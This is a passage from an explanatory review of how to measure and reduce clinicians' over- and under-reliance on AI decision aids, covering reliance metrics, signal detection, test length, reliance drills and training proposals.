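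The scores also depend on the tool. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) asked 46 members of the public to decide from lists of symptoms whether imaginary patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. Everyone used two tools, each wrong on half of the 60 cases shown. One was trained on balanced data, while the other was trained mostly on dengue cases and diagnosed dengue too often. Average RAIR was 0.55 and average RSR was 0.58 with the balanced tool, compared with 0.12 and 0.75 with the dengue-heavy tool. Participants probably noticed the dengue-heavy tool's pattern of errors and began rejecting its advice even when it was right. A hospital should therefore not assume that a person's RSR with one tool will carry over to another.

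Chanda and colleagues classify their physicians' reliance as appropriate because the physicians accepted most right advice and resisted most wrong advice. The physicians did not meet the stricter standard set by Schemmer and colleagues, which requires a person with the tool to do better than either the person or the tool alone. CORA's answers were right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), so a physician who copied every one would be expected to score above the assisted average.

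### Telling good advice from bad

When a clinician becomes more willing to accept any advice, RAIR rises and RSR falls. Signal detection theory separates that general willingness from the ability to tell right advice from wrong. Berger and colleagues apply it to cases where the person and the tool disagree. The hit rate is the share of right advice that the person accepts, and the false-alarm rate is the share of wrong advice they accept. On a yes-or-no question, the hit rate equals RAIR and the false-alarm rate equals 1 − RSR.

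The formulas use a function, z, that converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. It gives 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%.

- Sensitivity: d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)
- Response bias: c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A d′ of zero means the person accepts wrong advice as readily as right advice, and higher values mean better discrimination. A positive c means a tendency to reject advice, and a negative c means a tendency to accept it.

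These measures can change how we interpret a result. In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with advice from an AI. Those who saw no explanations had an RSR of 72%, which the researchers took as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice. But their RAIR was only 30%. They accepted 30% of the right advice and 28% of the wrong advice, which gives a d′ of about 0.04, so their RSR was high because they rejected most advice, whether or not it was right.

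The dermatology physicians did better, with a hit rate of 64.3% and a false-alarm rate of 35.4%, which give a d′ of about 0.74 and a c of almost zero. Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets covering more than 41,000 judgments by dermatologists, colonoscopists and members of the public. When people disagreed with the AI, they accepted right advice 34% of the time and wrong advice 20% of the time. These averages give a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about 0.6, so people were poor at telling right advice from wrong and reluctant to change their minds.

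The best value of c depends on the tool and isn't always neutral. In the 219 cases where CORA and a physician disagreed and one of them was right, CORA was right in 171. That record justified accepting CORA's advice more often than the physicians did. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) proposes distinguishing the loss caused by relying on a tool too much or too little from the loss caused by failing to tell good advice from bad. The CORA cases allow a rough version of this. The physicians ended up right in 141 of the 219 cases. Always following CORA would have made that 171, so they missed 30 right answers through general reluctance. To get the remaining 48 right, they would have had to recognise when CORA was wrong.

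This arithmetic treats all errors as equally bad. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) derives the best threshold for suspicion from how common errors are and how good or bad each outcome is. Always following CORA would have corrected 61 more mistakes and caused 31 more harmful reversals, so it would have been the better policy unless a harmful reversal was at least about twice as bad as a missed correction. To decide whether its doctors defer too much, a hospital has to judge how bad each kind of error is relative to the other.

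Sensitivity and bias are also hard to calculate from a short test. If a clinician resists wrong advice on all four informative cases, the false-alarm rate is zero and z becomes infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes the usual correction, which adds one half to the count and one to the total, so 0 out of 4 becomes 0.5 out of 5, or 10%. The score then depends partly on the correction. In the dermatology study, 736 decisions produced only 48 informative cases, about one per physician, so its rates describe the group but give almost no information about any one physician.

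RAIR, RSR and d′ don't cover false reassurance because they leave out cases where the physician and the aid are both wrong at the start. There were 44 such decisions with CORA, and all of them stayed wrong. CORA's answer may have stopped some of those physicians from reconsidering.

Researchers can also apply signal detection to the diagnosis itself, with disease as the signal. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that accuracy and agreement with the AI can hide a change in how much evidence people demand before they decide. For example, a tool could lead radiologists to recall women on weaker evidence. The radiologists would catch more cancers but raise more false alarms, and their overall accuracy might stay the same.

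### When a citation seemed to support the wrong answer

Chanda and colleagues found a much larger difference when they divided the decisions by whether the physician thought the cited passages supported CORA's answer. When CORA was wrong and the physician saw no support for its answer, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases, an RSR of 92%. When the physician judged that at least one passage supported the wrong answer, the physician kept the right answer in only 8 of 23 cases, an RSR of 35%.

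Physicians also accepted correct advice more often when it had apparent support. RAIR was 17 of 50 without apparent support and 93 of 121 with it. In signal-detection terms, c was about 0.9 without apparent support, a strong tendency to reject advice, and about −0.6 with it. Citations that looked relevant seem to have made physicians more willing to accept advice in general, without helping them identify the wrong answers.

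Some of this extra acceptance was warranted, because apparent support was a useful clue that CORA was right. When CORA and the physician disagreed and one of them was right, it was CORA in 84% of cases with apparent support and 67% of cases without. Physicians relied too little on the unsupported answers, most of which were also right. But apparent support can also mislead. A passage can concern the right disease and drug without containing the evidence that would settle the question, and the physicians did not reliably notice when that evidence was missing.

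The link between citations and reversals has not been shown to be causal. Chanda and colleagues did not assign good and bad citations at random, and the physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer. A physician who already doubted the first answer may have found the passage more convincing, and would perhaps have changed the answer without it. The instructions asked physicians to rate support separately from whether they believed the answer, but they may not have been able to do so. The numbers are also small, and the 95% confidence interval for the 35% figure runs from 17% to 53%. Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that varies the correctness of the answer and the quality of the citations independently, which would show whether the citations caused the reversals.

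### Advice that comes as a number

Many decision aids give a risk estimate, which a clinician can follow partly. Researchers then use the weight of advice, which is the share of the distance to the tool's estimate that the clinician moves:

- Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (tool's estimate − first estimate)

A doctor who first puts a patient's risk of sepsis at 20%, sees the tool's score of 60% and settles on 30% has moved 10 of the 40 points toward the tool, so the weight given to its score is 0.25. The weight is 0 if the doctor ignores the tool and 1 if the doctor copies it.

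The formula doesn't include the correct answer, so it can't show whether a high weight is justified. If the doctor and the tool are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, the best estimate is halfway between their two estimates, which is a weight of 0.5. A more accurate tool warrants a higher weight. An average weight can also mislead, since a group averaging 0.5 may consist of doctors who all compromise or of doctors who either copy the tool or ignore it. The measure is unstable when the two estimates start close together and undefined when they are equal. It also doesn't account for treatment thresholds. A move from 20% to 30% matters a great deal if the hospital starts antibiotics at 25%, and perhaps not at all if it starts them at 50%.

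### Asking clinicians about themselves

A questionnaire would be a convenient substitute for test cases if it predicted behaviour, because it takes only a few minutes. The revised complacency-potential scale by Merritt and colleagues has ten statements, which form two separate scales. Five statements are about using automation to reduce workload, and five are about monitoring it, for example "Constantly monitoring an automated system's performance is a waste of time." They wrote it to replace a 1990s scale that mentioned video recorders and library card catalogues, and whose items did not group as its designers had expected.

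Merritt and colleagues tested their questionnaire on 475 people recruited online, who also estimated how often they would check the automation in imagined situations such as riding in a self-driving car. People who thought monitoring unnecessary expected to check less often, with a correlation of −0.38. The workload scale and the older questionnaire barely predicted these estimates. All the data were self-reported. The researchers did not observe anyone monitoring a machine, and they recommend studies that do, for example with eye tracking. The respondents were mostly familiar with everyday automation such as car navigation, so their answers may not resemble those of nurses or radiologists.

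*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared people's self-reported reliance on an AI system with their decisions. People who said they relied on the system followed its recommendations more often, but the correlation of 0.425 accounts for only 18% of the variation between people. It also does not show whether they followed wrong recommendations more often. In the first experiment by Vinas and colleagues, physicians' opinions of AI did not predict how far a false classification influenced them.

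Schemmer and colleagues explain that trust, which is an attitude, does not always match reliance, which is a behaviour. Someone may distrust a bank adviser and still decide that following the advice is the best choice available, or trust the adviser in general and reject a particular suggestion.

Some studies report an attitude as if it were behaviour. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026) had three physicians rank the outputs of three AI models on 315 cases by how willing they would be to adopt them. A wrong answer ranked first counted as over-reliance. But the physicians gave no initial answer and made no decision of their own, and they had to rank one output first even when all three were poor. The result shows which model they preferred, but not that any of them would have given up a correct judgment.

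### Do these measures matter in real care?

Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, argue that researchers pay too much attention to whether clinicians accept or reject a tool's answer. Doctors often use only part of a recommendation, or get an idea from it that leads to a different decision. Clinicians in an experiment also have to look at the tool, but on a busy ward the alert may arrive after the doctor has placed the order. The tool's task is usually a small part of the doctor's. An incorrect diagnosis from the software might lead a doctor to order another test or arrange an early follow-up, which could help the patient even though the experiment records an error. Sivaraman and colleagues add that clinicians find unplanned uses for tools, such as showing a tool's explanation to a patient.

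*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins et al., 2025) points out that LLMs make undue influence harder to measure. A doctor who discusses a case with a chatbot over ten messages doesn't accept or reject its advice at a single moment. A single reply may contain a correct diagnosis, a wrong dose and a sensible list of tests, and the doctor may use two of the three. An early reply can also shape which diagnoses the doctor considers, which leaves no uninfluenced first answer to compare with the last.

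These criticisms are sound about a tool's overall value. A tool with a poor RSR may still save lives if it is rarely wrong, and one that never misleads anyone may be useless. But harmful reversals still matter. A wrong suggestion may help if it prompts another test, while one that wrongly clears a patient may stop the doctor from ordering any. Researchers can find out which happens by recording the tests and treatments doctors choose as well as the diagnosis. Sivaraman and colleagues themselves want to make reliance measures more realistic, not abandon them. For example, they suggest that radiologists in a study write their findings as free text, as they would for a patient, instead of accepting or rejecting a label.

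Evidence of harm from over-reliance on LLMs is still limited, but Ibrahim and colleagues think this is partly because suitable measures don't exist. They also expect errors to become harder to notice as the systems improve. They recommend testing users with planted errors, recording whether they open the cited sources, and comparing their drafts with the final text to see how much came from the model. For some tasks, they also recommend following up days or weeks later, when the results of the advice are clear.

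Reliance measures fit best where a tool gives one answer to a question with one right answer, as in reading a mammogram. Even there, a trial of patient outcomes such as MASAI does not count harmful reversals, in which a clinician abandons a correct judgment after seeing the tool's wrong answer. A trial could measure both outcomes and reversals if radiologists recorded their own readings of a random sample of the images before seeing the software's result.

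## Can a test identify an individual clinician who is too easily influenced?

A short test can identify a clinician who nearly always gives in to wrong advice, but telling a moderately susceptible clinician from an adequate one takes far more cases. The dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues had only about one informative case per physician. With a single case, a physician scores either 0% or 100%, and neither score usefully predicts what they will do next time.

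### How long would the test have to be?

Suppose a clinician keeps the right answer in 13 of 20 informative cases, a relative self-reliance (RSR) of 65%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 43% to 82%, so the same score could come from someone who gives up right answers more than half the time or less than a fifth of the time.

A hospital can calculate the necessary length in advance if it decides which clinicians it wants to tell apart. Say it considers a true rate of 80% adequate and 65% too low. It accepts a 5% chance of failing a clinician whose true rate is 80%, and wants an 80% chance of failing one whose true rate is 65%. The usual normal approximation gives the number of informative cases, where 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to those two chances:

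- n = [(1.645 × √(0.80 × 0.20) + 0.842 × √(0.65 × 0.35)) ÷ (0.80 − 0.65)]² ≈ 50

Larger differences are much easier to detect. A test with ten informative cases and a pass mark of six would fail about 3% of clinicians with a true rate of 80% and 99% of those with a true rate of 20%.

The whole test has to be longer than 50 cases, because a case is informative only if the tool is wrong and the clinician was right at first:

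- Total cases = informative cases needed ÷ (share of cases where the tool is wrong × share of those the clinician first gets right)

In the dermatology study, the tool was wrong in 12.5% of decisions, and physicians' initial answers had been right in 52% of those. At these rates, a test would need about 770 cases to yield 50 informative ones, which would take more than 25 hours at two minutes a case. If the examiners made the tool wrong half the time, about 190 cases would be enough. But clinicians who see that many errors may start to distrust the tool, as people did with the dengue-heavy tool in the experiment by von Felten and colleagues. Easier cases would shorten the test further, because clinicians would get more of them right at first, but they would also be less revealing, since few people abandon an obvious answer.

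### What a pass mark does

With a fixed number of cases, moving the pass mark reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. The figures below come from the binomial distribution.

| Informative cases | Pass mark | Clinicians with a true rate of 80% who fail | Clinicians with a true rate of 65% who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13 | 3% | 60% |
| 20 | 15 | 20% | 25% |
| 20 | 17 | 59% | 4% |
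| 50 | 36 | 6% | 19% |

If susceptible clinicians are uncommon, most of those who fail a short test will be adequate. Suppose a hospital has 90 adequate clinicians with a true rate of 80% and ten susceptible ones with a true rate of 65%. With 20 informative cases and a pass mark of 15, about 18 adequate clinicians and seven or eight susceptible ones would fail. With 50 cases and a pass mark of 36, about five adequate clinicians and eight susceptible ones would fail.

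These calculations also assume that every case is equally hard, which has been difficult to achieve in medical exams. *Digital Imaging in Cytopathology* explains that US law requires periodic tests of the people who read cervical smears. The College of American Pathologists has at least three referees check each of its reference slides, then tests the slide on at least 20 participants. But *Scientific issues related to the cytology proficiency testing regulations* cites a study of three slides that all had the same official diagnosis. Examinees gave that diagnosis 92% and 94% of the time for two of the slides, but 67% of the time for the third, so a candidate's result could depend on which slide came up. A test of susceptibility would need wrong suggestions that are equally tempting, as well as cases that are equally hard.

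### What airports have learned from testing individuals

Airports have tested individual security screeners on a large scale for years, using a technique called threat image projection. Software inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into images of passengers' bags and records whether the screener notices. The screener receives no advice, so the technique measures the ability to find hidden objects rather than the ability to resist bad advice. It is still a useful precedent because it scores each person on planted problems during ordinary work.

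Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million projected images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They wanted to know how many images a screener must see before the score becomes reliable. Reliability in this sense is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people, with the rest coming from chance:

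- Reliability = variance of true scores ÷ (variance of true scores + variance of errors)

By the usual standards, a reliability of 0.7 is enough for a first indication or for comparing groups, but a score that has consequences for the individual should reach at least 0.8 and ideally 0.9. On average over the eight half-year periods, screeners needed 125 images to reach 0.7, 214 to reach 0.8 and 481 to reach 0.9. The number of images needed grew over the years as the average hit rate rose, because screeners who all score near the maximum are hard to tell apart. In the last period, reaching 0.9 would have taken 728 images, more than any screener had seen.

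Applying the same formula to susceptibility requires knowing how much clinicians' true RSRs vary. If they averaged 65% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a test with 20 informative cases would have a reliability of only about 0.48, and reaching 0.8 would take about 87 cases. If the standard deviation were 5 points, reaching 0.8 would take about 360. Researchers have yet to measure this variation well, so a test of a few dozen cases could be fairly good or almost useless.

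The airport scores did predict performance on a more realistic task, in which auditors sent people through the checkpoint with real prohibited items in their bags. A screener whose projected-image score was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the item.

### Do clinicians differ, and do the differences last?

The largest study of individual differences suggests that radiologists differ in how much AI helps or harms them. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, compared 140 radiologists' readings of chest X-rays with and without AI. The radiologists estimated the probability of each of 15 findings on a scale of 0 to 100, and the researchers measured how far each estimate was from the truth. The effect of AI assistance ranged from reducing a radiologist's average error by 1.4 points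 to increasing it by 1.3.

Some of that range is due to chance, because each radiologist read only 30 to 120 images in each condition. Yu and colleagues therefore used a statistical method that moves noisy individual results towards the group average. After this adjustment, the half of the radiologists who gained most improved by an average of 0.47 points, while the other half got worse by an average of 0.36. If the differences had been due only to chance, the adjustment should have removed nearly all of this gap.

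Years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools did not predict how AI assistance affected a radiologist, either separately or together, so a hospital could not have used a staff list to predict who would benefit. This doesn't contradict the experiments in which wrong advice misled less experienced staff more, because most of those compared trainees or novices with specialists and measured the response to wrong advice. Yu and colleagues compared radiologists with one another and measured the net effect of right and wrong advice. Their results show that this net effect varies between radiologists, but not which radiologists resist wrong advice poorly.

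Radiologists' skill was not significantly related to their benefit from AI when the researchers measured the two on separate sets of cases. Weaker radiologists had also seemed to gain more when the researchers used the same cases for both measurements, because a radiologist who reads a case unusually badly by chance will probably do better on the second reading, with or without help. The same effect, regression to the mean, would distort any retest of clinicians who had failed a test of susceptibility. As a group they would score higher the second time even if nothing about them had changed.

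To find out whether susceptibility is a stable trait, researchers would need to test the same clinicians repeatedly, weeks apart and with different tools. Such data seem to be missing. Some evidence does suggest lasting differences between people. Ibrahim and colleagues cite research in which people who enjoy effortful thinking less over-relied more on AI. They add that people without this trait also accept answers unchecked when a task demands more time or attention than they have.

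Other evidence suggests that automation bias depends heavily on circumstances. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that automation bias was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks from their own work, and stronger when online workers judged matters in which they had no stake. But the radiologists in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues showed that expertise and a familiar task do not guarantee resistance.

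*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, reports that earlier findings on time pressure conflict, possibly because its effect depends on the task. Fatigue can change performance within minutes. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss aviation-security research centre, describes a study in which airport screeners with a high workload began to miss more projected threats after ten minutes. That study measured detection, but a tired clinician may also have less energy to question a suggestion.

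If susceptibility does vary from day to day, examiners would need to spread the cases over several days, and preferably over day and night shifts, rather than give a longer test on a single day. Suppose a clinician's true rate varies daily around its long-run average with a standard deviation of 8 points. Even a thousand cases in one sitting would leave an uncertainty of about 16 points either way in that average, because they would give a precise measurement only of that day's rate.

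### How people behave when they know it is a test

Clinicians who know that a test contains wrong suggestions will look for them, so they may resist them better in the test than at the end of a clinic, when they are less alert. A clinician can also get a perfect RSR by rejecting every suggestion. Examiners can stop clinicians from passing this way by also scoring cases in which the clinician is likely to be wrong and the tool is right, but this makes the test even longer.

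Hiding the test is difficult. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 projected images. By their ratings, 34% of the images had visible flaws or showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners may learn to spot the flaws instead of the weapons. Buser and colleagues found that hit rates were higher for projected images than for real items auditors smuggled in, so a screener who detects 90% of the projections will probably detect less than 90% of real threats.

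Planted errors can also change how people respond to genuine ones. When an airport screener reports a suspicious object, the software immediately shows whether it was a projected test image. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who encounter threats only as projections may wrongly assume that a bag is safe once the system reports no projection. Similarly, a doctor who questions a suggestion might drop a sound objection after learning that the suggestion was not part of a test.

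### Planting errors in live clinical work

Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose using this kind of test in ordinary work. In a reliance drill, an organisation secretly makes an AI system's advice worse and checks whether the user notices. The researchers compare these drills to the fake scam emails that companies send their own staff. Their procedure has five steps: choose the errors, assess the risk, run the drill, look for unintended harm and correct any over-reliance.

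Their medical example is a hypothetical AI assistant that drafts doctors' replies to patients' emails. The assistant inserts a small but medically important mistake in about one draft in a thousand. If the doctor tries to send that draft, the software blocks it and flags the doctor as potentially over-reliant. Doctors could suspend these drills when an email needed an urgent reply.

At one seeded error per thousand emails, the drill would disrupt little work, but collecting 50 observations would take 50,000 emails. A single failure is weak evidence, so Hunter and colleagues' simplest rule, that a user passes by reporting every mistake, is harsh. A doctor who catches 80% of seeded errors has a 67% chance of missing at least one of five. Hunter and colleagues also define over-reliance as following advice on a problem one would have solved better alone, but the drill doesn't record what the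 doctor would have written unaided. They assume that a competent doctor would not have made the mistake, which is reasonable for a gross dosing error but less so for a difficult diagnosis.

Patients would need protection from the seeded errors. Hunter and colleagues recommend confining drills to a training environment wherever the organisation can't be sure of stopping an error before it causes harm. They would be strictest in settings with time pressure, irreversible decisions or few backups. A hospital would also have to block any order based on the false advice, tell the clinician at once and remove the advice from the record before a colleague could act on it.

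Some airports avoid much of this risk by inserting complete stored images of bags between those of real passengers. A radiology department could similarly mix in old scans whose diagnosis is known and attach false suggestions to some of them. No current patient's care would depend on those suggestions, and the department could attach correct suggestions to other old scans to detect under-reliance. But reading the old scans would take time away from real patients, and the method wouldn't work for a clinician who has the patient in the room.

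Drills may also do harm even when no patient is injured. Hunter and colleagues mention that they could make staff anxious, lead doctors to switch to unmonitored chatbots, or make doctors too sceptical of good advice. They recommend explaining after each drill that the tool is often right. They outline a randomised trial with at least 150 medical students to test whether drills reduce over-reliance or merely replace it with under-reliance, but present no results.

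### What routine records can reveal

Hospitals can also study the advice clinicians accept or override during their work. This involves no deception and yields far more observations per person. Penda Health, a network of primary-care clinics in Nairobi, did this with AI Consult, an LLM that checks a clinician's notes during the visit. The program shows green for no concern, yellow for advice the clinician may open, and red for a serious problem the clinician must acknowledge. The clinician can then change the decision or leave it.

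*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), a study by Penda and OpenAI, covers 57 clinicians who had the tool and 49 who did not. Penda calculated each clinician's "left in red" rate, the share of visits that ended with a red warning unresolved. For clinicians without the tool, the program ran invisibly and recorded the warnings it would have shown, which gave a baseline.

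In the first weeks, both groups left 35% to 40% of visits in red, so the warnings had little effect. Penda reviewed the warnings and judged them generally good. It then introduced coaching and told each clinician their rate and how they ranked among their colleagues. Many were surprised by their rank. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among those without it.

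Clinicians responded very differently. At the 10th percentile, where a clinician left fewer warnings unresolved than 90% of colleagues, the rate fell from 20% to zero. At the 90th percentile, it worsened again towards the end of the study, which Korom and colleagues attribute to possible disengagement. Clinicians had a median of 395 visits each, so these rates are much more precise than any from a short test. For a clinician who left 20% of 395 visits in red, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points.

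A high rate often, but not always, reflected under-reliance. Independent physicians found a diagnostic error in 46% of the visits where the final diagnosis warning was red, compared with 21% where it was green. The warnings were therefore informative, but the physicians found no error in more than half of the diagnoses left in red. Korom and colleagues also note that a clinician might not have seen a warning, not have read it, or have rejected it deliberately.

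*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a later trial of the same tool in which experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts. The experts rated 92% of the alerts as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%, and the experts considered the clinician's decision justified in only 28%. Even if every refusal was unjustified, 484 of the 716 unjustified decisions came from clinicians who had followed at least part of the advice. Many of the problems may therefore have been incomplete responses to good advice. Better compliance might not have changed much for patients, since the trial found no significant difference in treatment failure between clinicians with and without the tool.

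The same records contain very little evidence about over-reliance. The experts rated only 42 of the 1,000 alerts as unsafe or inappropriate, fewer than one for each of the 52 clinicians with the tool. A clinician who followed every alert, including those 42, would have an excellent left-in-red rate. Ranking staff by that rate rewards compliance, and clinicians could also improve their ranking by rewording their notes until the light turned green. To find out who follows bad advice, a clinic would have to review cases in which the alert was wrong, and collecting enough of them to judge any one clinician would take a long time.

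## What should clinicians be taught about tools they cannot inspect?

A hospital can seldom tell which of its clinicians are too easily influenced, so most teaching has to reach everyone who uses a decision aid. Clinicians can learn how an opaque tool has performed on past patients and how to check its advice against the patient in front of them, even though they can't learn how it arrived at a particular answer. Most proposals for teaching these things rest on reasoning and expert opinion, and trials are needed to show whether they work.

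### What a clinician can know about an opaque tool

Clinicians should know what the tool is for. Some hospitals use software to flag scans that look serious so that a radiologist reads them sooner, but a radiologist still reads all the others. *Cognitive biases and appropriate confidence in artificial intelligence (AI)-assisted clinical reasoning*, guidance from Health Education England, which was then the English health service's training body, draws on interviews about such tools in which interviewees worried that staff under pressure would come to treat a missing flag as a sign of low risk. The software only changes the order in which scans are read, and a scan without a flag may still show cancer.

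Clinicians also need to know which patients the developers tested the tool on. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI in sepsis care, raises the concern that models can do worse in hospitals or patient groups unlike those they were trained on, missing more cases in some groups and giving more false alerts in others. The review cites an analysis of 21 studies of AI in intensive care, about three-quarters of which lacked external validation, meaning a test on patients from somewhere else.

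An overall error rate can hide a much higher rate in a small group. Suppose a tool misses 5% of cases among 900 younger patients with a disease and 30% among 100 older ones. It misses 7.5% overall, which is a poor guide for a doctor on a geriatric ward. A tool's measured accuracy also depends on how the correct answer was defined. Nguyen and colleagues mention a study at three hospitals in which reviewers of patient records agreed in only 36% of cases on when sepsis had begun. A vendor's claim that its alert arrives hours before sepsis begins can be no more reliable than the start times used to calculate it.

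Known failures, such as those caused by a sepsis score's reliance on heart rate, are the easiest facts to use at the bedside. A hospital could put them on one page with the tool's purpose, test population and error rates. The page would need a date, because a model's performance can change over time.

Clinicians need more explanation of confidence scores, because similar-looking numbers can mean different things. A score may estimate the chance that the patient has the disease or the chance that the tool's label is correct, or it may be only a ranking. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026) describes the MASAI breast-screening trial, in which software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. A score of 10 put the mammogram in the high-risk group, which two radiologists read, but it did not mean that the woman certainly had cancer.

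If a tool gives its confidence as a percentage, clinicians should ask whether the tool is calibrated. A calibrated tool is right in about 90 of every 100 cases where it reports 90% confidence, and in about 60 of every 100 where it reports 60%. A hospital can check this by comparing the tool's past outputs with the final diagnoses.

Lessons on confidence scores might have helped the French pathologists who accepted the software's wrong grades despite low scores, and those who rejected its correct diagnoses despite high ones.

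### What an alert means when the disease is rare

Vendors often describe a tool by its sensitivity, the share of ill patients it flags, and its specificity, the share of healthy patients it does not flag. The chance that a flagged patient is ill is a different number, which also depends on how common the disease is. Suppose a tool has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90% and is used on 1,000 patients in each of two settings.

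| | Disease in 20% of patients | Disease in 1% of patients |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 200 | 10 |
| True alerts | 180 | 9 |
| False alerts | 80 | 99 |
| Chance that an alert is true | 180 ÷ 260 = 69% | 9 ÷ 108 = 8% |
| Ill patients without an alert | 20 of 740 (2.7%) | 1 of 892 (0.1%) |

In the second setting, 11 of every 12 alerts are false, though the tool tells ill patients from healthy ones as well as it does in the first. A doctor who expects this has no reason to treat an alert as a diagnosis, or to conclude from a run of false alarms that the software is broken. An 8% chance of a dangerous disease may still justify a quick blood test.

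The same calculation works for a single patient if the doctor uses odds. Dividing the sensitivity by the share of healthy patients flagged gives 90% ÷ 10% = 9, and an alert multiplies the odds of disease by that number:

- Odds after the alert = odds before the alert × sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity)

If a tool's result multiplies the odds of disease by nine, a doctor who thinks disease is 50% likely starts at odds of 1 to 1 and ends at 9 to 1, or 90%. One who starts at 1% ends at about 8%. This calculation is correct only if the tool adds new information. If the doctor's suspicion came from a fever and a fast pulse, and the score relies on the same two signs, multiplying the odds by nine counts them twice.

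General practitioners especially need this lesson. Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, note that serious disease is uncommon among patients who first come to a general practice. If a tool that works well in a hospital were used in general practice, a larger share of its alerts would therefore be false, even if its sensitivity and specificity stayed the same. Those might also change, since patients who come early often have milder signs.

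### What educators have proposed

Competency lists set out what a clinician should know or be able to do. For *Competencies for the Use of Artificial Intelligence-Based Tools by Health Care Professionals* (2023), researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center and IBM Watson Health interviewed 15 experts in 2021. The team settled on six domains with 25 subcompetencies, according to HealthITAnalytics' *Researchers Outline AI-Related Clinical Competencies for Health Professionals*:

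- basic knowledge of AI
- its social and ethical implications
- clinical encounters that involve AI
- evidence-based evaluation of tools
- analysis of workflow
- learning and improvement in practice

The interviews took place before ChatGPT appeared, so the experts were unlikely to have today's chatbots in mind. A heading such as "AI-enhanced clinical encounters" also gives schools a topic but no method for teaching residents to reject a wrong answer. Other groups have since written their own lists. The *IACAI AI Integration Framework* (2026), from MedBiquitous, a programme of the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC), has 12 domains. *What the AI era doctor should know* (2026), a review of competencies proposed for medical students, describes the recommendations as fragmented.

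Health Education England's guidance starts from the mistakes clinicians make and names five biases. Automation bias leads to over-reliance, as does confirmation bias, the uncritical acceptance of advice that matches one's own view. Aversion bias is scepticism towards AI despite good evidence for it, and rejection bias is dismissing advice because it contradicts one's intuition. Alert fatigue makes people ignore alerts after too many false ones. The list usefully treats under-reliance as seriously as over-reliance. People interviewed for the guidance wanted training that helps clinicians recognise these biases in themselves.

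Heslin (2026), in *When Clinical AI and Learner Reasoning Conflict*, proposes a method for the moment when a trainee and a tool disagree. Heslin, an emergency physician, argues that supervisors now respond inconsistently or not at all, and that trainees learn from whatever their supervisors do. Her method, SEED, has four stages, each with questions for the supervisor to ask:

- Surface: What did you conclude, and how does the tool's recommendation differ?
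- Explore: Which findings weighed most with you, and what information does the tool use?
- Evaluate: What might the tool be missing, how confident are you, and what happens if either of you is wrong?
- Decide: What will you do, how will you record it, and what follow-up does the patient need?

Of these proposals, SEED gives teachers the most practical guidance for everyday teaching. Heslin has not tested it and leaves its evaluation to future work. It also starts only when the trainee and the tool disagree, so it doesn't prompt the supervisor to ask anything when both have made the same mistake. Health Education England's warning about confirmation bias addresses that case.

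Opacity also limits how fully some of SEED's questions can be answered. The hospital may know which information goes into a tool but not how much weight the tool gives each item. Heslin suggests that supervisors also ask the tool why its answer differs from the trainee's. A large language model's explanation may not describe what drove its answer, but the trainee can still check the explanation's claims against the patient.

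In *Deskilling and Automation Bias*, a blog post for medical educators, Warm wants software to display a range of confidence and clinicians to write a short reason for agreeing or disagreeing with its output. A range of 45% to 90% looks less precise than a single figure of 70% and would prompt clinicians to look more closely.

### The habits and the reasons for them

Clinicians should form and record an answer before they see the tool's advice. Health Education England explains that people may stop looking for contrary evidence once they have a prediction that seems reasonable, and may never fully form their own opinion. Its interviewees suggested that software withhold its advice until the clinician has entered a view, then ask whether the advice changed it. Radiologists in the MASAI trial read each image first without the software's marks and then with them, though the trial did not test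 that step separately.

Answering first does not guarantee that clinicians will resist automation bias. The radiologists in Milan who read the image first still gave up many correct readings. According to the guidance, people are also more likely to wrongly reject advice that comes late. Some clinicians who think first want only reassurance. Dreher and colleagues interviewed 17 trainee general practitioners in Germany, nine of whom used AI to check assessments they had already made. One said they would "really just want it confirmed".

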